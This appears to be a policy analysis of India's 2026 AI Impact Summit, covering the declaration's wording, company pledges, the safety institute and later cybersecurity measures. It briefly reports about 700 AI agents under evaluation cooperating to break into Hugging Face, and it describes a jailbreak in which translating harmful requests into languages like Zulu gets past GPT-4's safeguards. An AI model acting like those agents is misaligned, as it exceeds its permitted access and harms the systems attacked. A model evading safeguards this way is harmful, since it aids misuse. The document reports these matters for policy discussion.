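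The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. It wanted sector regulators to govern how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary published just before the summit, advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. That allows compulsory testing before release, but only as an exception.

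Unlike the available accounts of the summit documents, the government's summary of the guidelines names loss of control over AI systems as a risk, along with AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. It recommends mandatory human oversight and safeguards in sensitive and critical sectors to guard against loss of control, which is sensible for a hospital or a power grid.

An oversight rule for the places where India uses AI would have done little about the incidents of summer 2026. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, recount how about 700 AI agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The rule would not have covered this failure, because the agents were still being evaluated at an AI lab abroad and no Indian hospital or grid operator was involved.

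The committee also wanted India's risk assessment to be based on empirical evidence of harm. Regulators can count complaints and study cases of deepfakes or biased lending decisions. But to act in time on a severe harm that has not yet happened, they would have to accept laboratory tests and near misses as evidence.

Ravindran himself now wants more than the guidelines provide. He and Jayat Joshi call for independent checks, rules that give different users different levels of access, and mandatory incident reporting. They consider India's guidelines well designed but write that the country still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

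#### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

That seems like a job for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, whose planned tasks include research, draft standards and testing methods. Official accounts differ on whether it exists. Krishnan wrote in November 2025 that the Mission "has instituted" it, but the Press Information Bureau's paper of 8 February 2026 described India as still "establishing" it. Less than two weeks later, Vaishnaw counted twelve institutes. By September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) treated it as established, but on 1 October the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one.

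The likeliest explanation is that India has a network of universities under the institute's name but not yet a body that can independently test the most capable models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that independent testing should come before another set of principles. He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian lab trains a model at frontier scale or a system causes widespread harm in India. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants a regulator to have the power now to delay an unsafe release, though such a regulator would still need someone able to do the tests.

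In July, Krishnan said that the government was using available AI models to test India's critical digital systems for weaknesses, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). He estimated that those models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the work. He was also negotiating with American officials for access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software with a more advanced model.

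## How much weight frontier risk received compared with inclusion and adoption

India gave safety one of the summit's seven working groups. Four of the others dealt mainly with spreading AI or teaching people to use it. This division of the formal work doesn't show how much attention each subject got, since delegates discussing AI in hospitals could also talk about safety. If anything, one in seven overstates frontier risk's share, because neither of the safety group's two products is known to cover dangerous capabilities.

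### The words of the New Delhi Declaration

By length, safety did no worse than the other subjects in the New Delhi Declaration. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a section for each working group, and the one on "Secure and Trusted AI" runs to about 100 words, as long as almost any other. The endorsers also "recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons, while they only "take note of" the charter on AI resources. The vocabulary is much less even:

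| Word | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| Access | 7 |
| Adoption | 6 |
| Security | 2 |
| Safety | 0 |
| Risk | 0 |
| Frontier | 0 |
| Inclusion or inclusive | 0 |

One of the six uses of "adoption" concerns technical solutions for security, and the other five concern AI itself.

The declaration contains little about frontier risk, even in terms that a word count would miss. The only drawback of AI it mentions is the demand on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The endorsers note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", a phrase broad enough that it could cover anything from biological weapons to stolen passwords. The declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, although Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) describes it as cautious about risks including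 all three.

"Inclusion" did as badly as "safety" on this count, but more of its meaning was kept, because "access" covers much of what people mean by inclusion, while "security" leaves out harm that involves no attacker.

Tejas Bharadwaj, in his chapter of the book by Singh and colleagues, counted references to AI safety in all four summit declarations:

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsers |
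|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |

Two of the endorser figures here differ from Bharadwaj's. He counts nine countries for Seoul but names ten, and he counts 92 countries for New Delhi plus the two organisations. The ministry's numbered list has 92 entries including those organisations, the EU and the fund, which are listed last. Bharadwaj's counts of safety references also don't adjust for the length or purpose of each text, and a high count is unsurprising for Bletchley, which was a meeting about safety. Adjusting for length might narrow the gap between 15 and 6 references but could not change the count of zero.

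### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the opening ceremony on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes two voluntary pledges:

- Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI, to help policymakers and researchers study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
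- Companies will strengthen their testing of AI in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists eleven signers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Singh and colleagues put the total at thirteen. Two other companies declined to sign. In his podcast with Nidhi Singh, Ravindran said their refusal had sidetracked the process, but he did not name them.

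In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies made pledges about severe AI risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the pledges were meant to get companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them. The strictest pledge was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below the limit.

Under the Seoul pledges, a company should decide in advance whether it would be an unacceptable risk for its model to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and how it would respond. The New Delhi pledges are about publishing usage statistics and improving tests in languages such as Hindi or Swahili.

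The language pledge could still reduce severe risks. Yong, Menghini and Bach found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often got past GPT-4's safeguards. Companies would catch this problem if they tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Zulu, not just whether it speaks Zulu well.

Ravindran defends the usage pledge by arguing that policymakers need measurements before they know what to worry about. He counts job displacement as a safety issue because he doesn't think AI is ready to take over a role and act independently. That is a good reason to collect the data, but aggregated figures show what most customers do and wouldn't reveal one person planning an attack among millions of ordinary users.

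Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the official text of the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on risk. The text did not cancel the Seoul pledges, so the comparison shows what India asked of companies in 2026 rather than everything they have promised.

### The claim that 60 per cent of events concerned safety

Ravindran argues that the summit's programme gave safety plenty of attention. He said on his podcast with Singh that more than 60 per cent of events and discussions "focused on issues such as access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The episode notes list the topics as safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, omitting access, which is probably the broadest item on his list.

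Ravindran's definition covers a panel on cheap processors for start-ups and one on research exchanges between India and Kenya. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports over 500 curated sessions. Sixty per cent would be at least 300 of them, but Ravindran introduced the percentage with "I would say" and gave no breakdown. Someone would have to sort the session list by a written definition to find out how many concerned safety in the ordinary sense, let alone frontier risk.

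Attendees heard a lot about safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) mentions discussions involving AI Safety Connect and The Future Society, two groups that work on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, presented the International AI Safety Report, which covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI.

DGA Group found that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were largely absent from high-level public discussions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one exception. Perrigo reports that he warned in his keynote that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and could make a global totalitarian regime possible. The hall was more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

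Frontier risk received more attention in the programme than in the declaration or the pledges. A programme can show what people wanted to discuss, but it doesn't commit any government or company to act.

### India's priorities or the price of agreement?

The missing words could reflect what India wanted, or what it gave up so that 90 countries would agree. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that went to EU delegations on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text, so there was no last-minute bargain over them. By then, the drafters had changed "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" to "Access for Social Empowerment". Two days earlier, India's press office had still used "Safe" and "Inclusion" for the working groups. This suggests, but does not prove, that the changes came from negotiation.

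DGA Group also thinks outside pressure softened the text, and says the AI Safety Commons became the Trusted AI Commons during negotiations. It doesn't name its source or the country that applied the pressure.

The United States is the most likely candidate, though this is an inference from its public position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also criticised policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks" and called climate and equity "risk-focused obsessions". The declaration does not contain the words safety, risk, climate, equity or governance. It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign in 2025. Kratsios spoke ten days after the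 draft went out, so his speech did not change it, but the speech is a good guide to what his government would have asked for.

India wanted many countries to sign the declaration. The government delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures, Free Malaysia Today reported, and the final list includes Russia and Ukraine as well as Iran and Israel. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's products because it thought they duplicated United Nations work, according to DGA Group.

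Still, broad agreement can include risk. The United States, China and India all joined the Bletchley declaration, which refers to AI safety 15 times. India also hosted a meeting in July 2024 at which ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, or GPAI (2024), acknowledged risks from "particularly advanced AI systems", including safety, security and malicious use. The 2024 text shows that India had no fixed objection to such wording. The same wording may have been impossible in 2026, however, because GPAI was a smaller group without China or Russia, and Joe Biden was still the American president when it met.

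India probably did not try hard to keep "safety" in the declaration. Bharadwaj writes that it did not push for the word, and Krishnan had already described a move away from safety. Kratsios, like Modi, contrasted fear of AI with hope, so India and the United States had little to disagree about on that point. On 20 February they signed a bilateral statement, which did not need the agreement of 90 governments, and promised an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

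India most likely chose to put adoption first and then accepted weaker wording to get everyone to sign. Losing "safe" would have mattered little to India, but losing "inclusion" was probably more awkward, because the government had put up posters all over Delhi declaring that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE".

### Critics of the agenda

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control. He told Nolan that delegates had discussed these risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and safety campaigner, was more welcoming, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential", but he wanted governments to build binding law on them.

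Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, took the US signature as evidence that the agenda suited industry rather than the public. Brookings saw it as a possible sign that the United States will accept voluntary cooperation. Both can be true, because the US government can easily support a text that requires nothing of American companies.

Other critics thought the summit had also done too little for inclusion. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) point out that the declaration contains no concrete commitments to open-source AI, while recent trade agreements require countries, including India, to facilitate foreign digital services and data flows. They argue that the binding rules favour the big AI companies, while the promises to everyone else are voluntary.

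Chandrasekhar and Ávila also worry about who will benefit from open resources. A group of volunteers might record and transcribe thousands of hours of speech in their language and publish it for anyone to use. A large company could then train a commercial model on the recordings without paying the volunteers or letting them influence the product. Chandrasekhar and Ávila want licences that require companies to give something back, such as money for maintenance or access to computing power.

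The concentration of power was an even larger omission from the declaration. Nolan reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, said that every government and hospital using AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". Bengio warned against a world in which two dominant powers each control a part. His concern is about both inclusion, because other countries lose their say, and frontier risk, because powerful AI could help one country dominate the rest.

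Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions about lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists.

#### The case for a different kind of safety

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, liked the summit's tagline, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She thought it made happiness and human flourishing credible subjects for an AI summit. Nidhi Singh argues that the New Delhi summit did include a conversation about safety, but in a different form from the one at Bletchley.

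This is a good defence of the work on languages and health, which earlier summits had neglected. It is a much weaker defence of how the summit handled frontier risk, because the declaration and the pledges leave out the danger of AI-assisted weapons or loss of control rather than recasting it in terms suited to the Global South.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a different reason for modest expectations. He argued that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries have hardly any leverage. If he is right, stronger words in New Delhi would have achieved little. But Kratsios told the summit that more than three-quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. Ravindran thinks India could use access to its large market as leverage, as it has in other sectors. The threat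 of keeping a product out would give India some say in how its maker tests it.

### What India did after AI hacking improved

AI's hacking ability rose sharply from April 2026, and Indian officials grew concerned about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a restricted model that is very good at finding software flaws. By early July the government was planning a unified command against threats from such models, according to *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026). Around the same time, Krishnan said that existing laws had handled the first problems with AI but that India might need a dedicated AI law as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

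IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that Krishnan was also trying to get access to Mythos for India's own defences, but that American export restrictions were an obstacle. On 13 July, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026), he said there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in models, data and computing. This was a clear change of emphasis from officials' earlier preference for small models.

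Prasada told parliament on 30 July that AI "may increase systemic cyber risks" by automating the search for targets and helping attackers exploit flaws faster. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) lists the measures he described, including exercises for 1,470 people from 345 organisations and a new certificate in AI security. By November the telecoms ministry had held three or four rounds of talks with network operators about AI-led attacks, according to Business Standard's *Telecom ministry, carriers working on preventing AI-led cyber attacks* (2026).

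These defences are sensible and go well beyond what the declaration calls for, but they cover only one kind of frontier risk. They protect Indian networks without restricting what developers may release. In August, the Business Standard opinion column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) urged India to build stronger systems for evaluating and overseeing frontier AI.

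Vaishnaw's overdue consultation paper could lead to such a system. When he announced it, he said it would cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills, and that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He did not list biological weapons or loss of human control.

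### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and DGA Group expects the United Arab Emirates to host the one after that. Ravindran wants the Geneva summit to keep the focus on the Global South and commit more resources to carrying out what governments agree to.

Bharadwaj proposes that Switzerland start talks on a shared institution for auditing AI models, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory funded jointly by its member countries. Testing the most capable models is expensive, and mostly large companies and a few state institutes can do it. A shared laboratory could give developing countries independent results, and India's search for access to Mythos shows why they might want such results. But American companies would have to hand over their models to the laboratory, and the US government, which rejects global governance of AI, would have to allow it.
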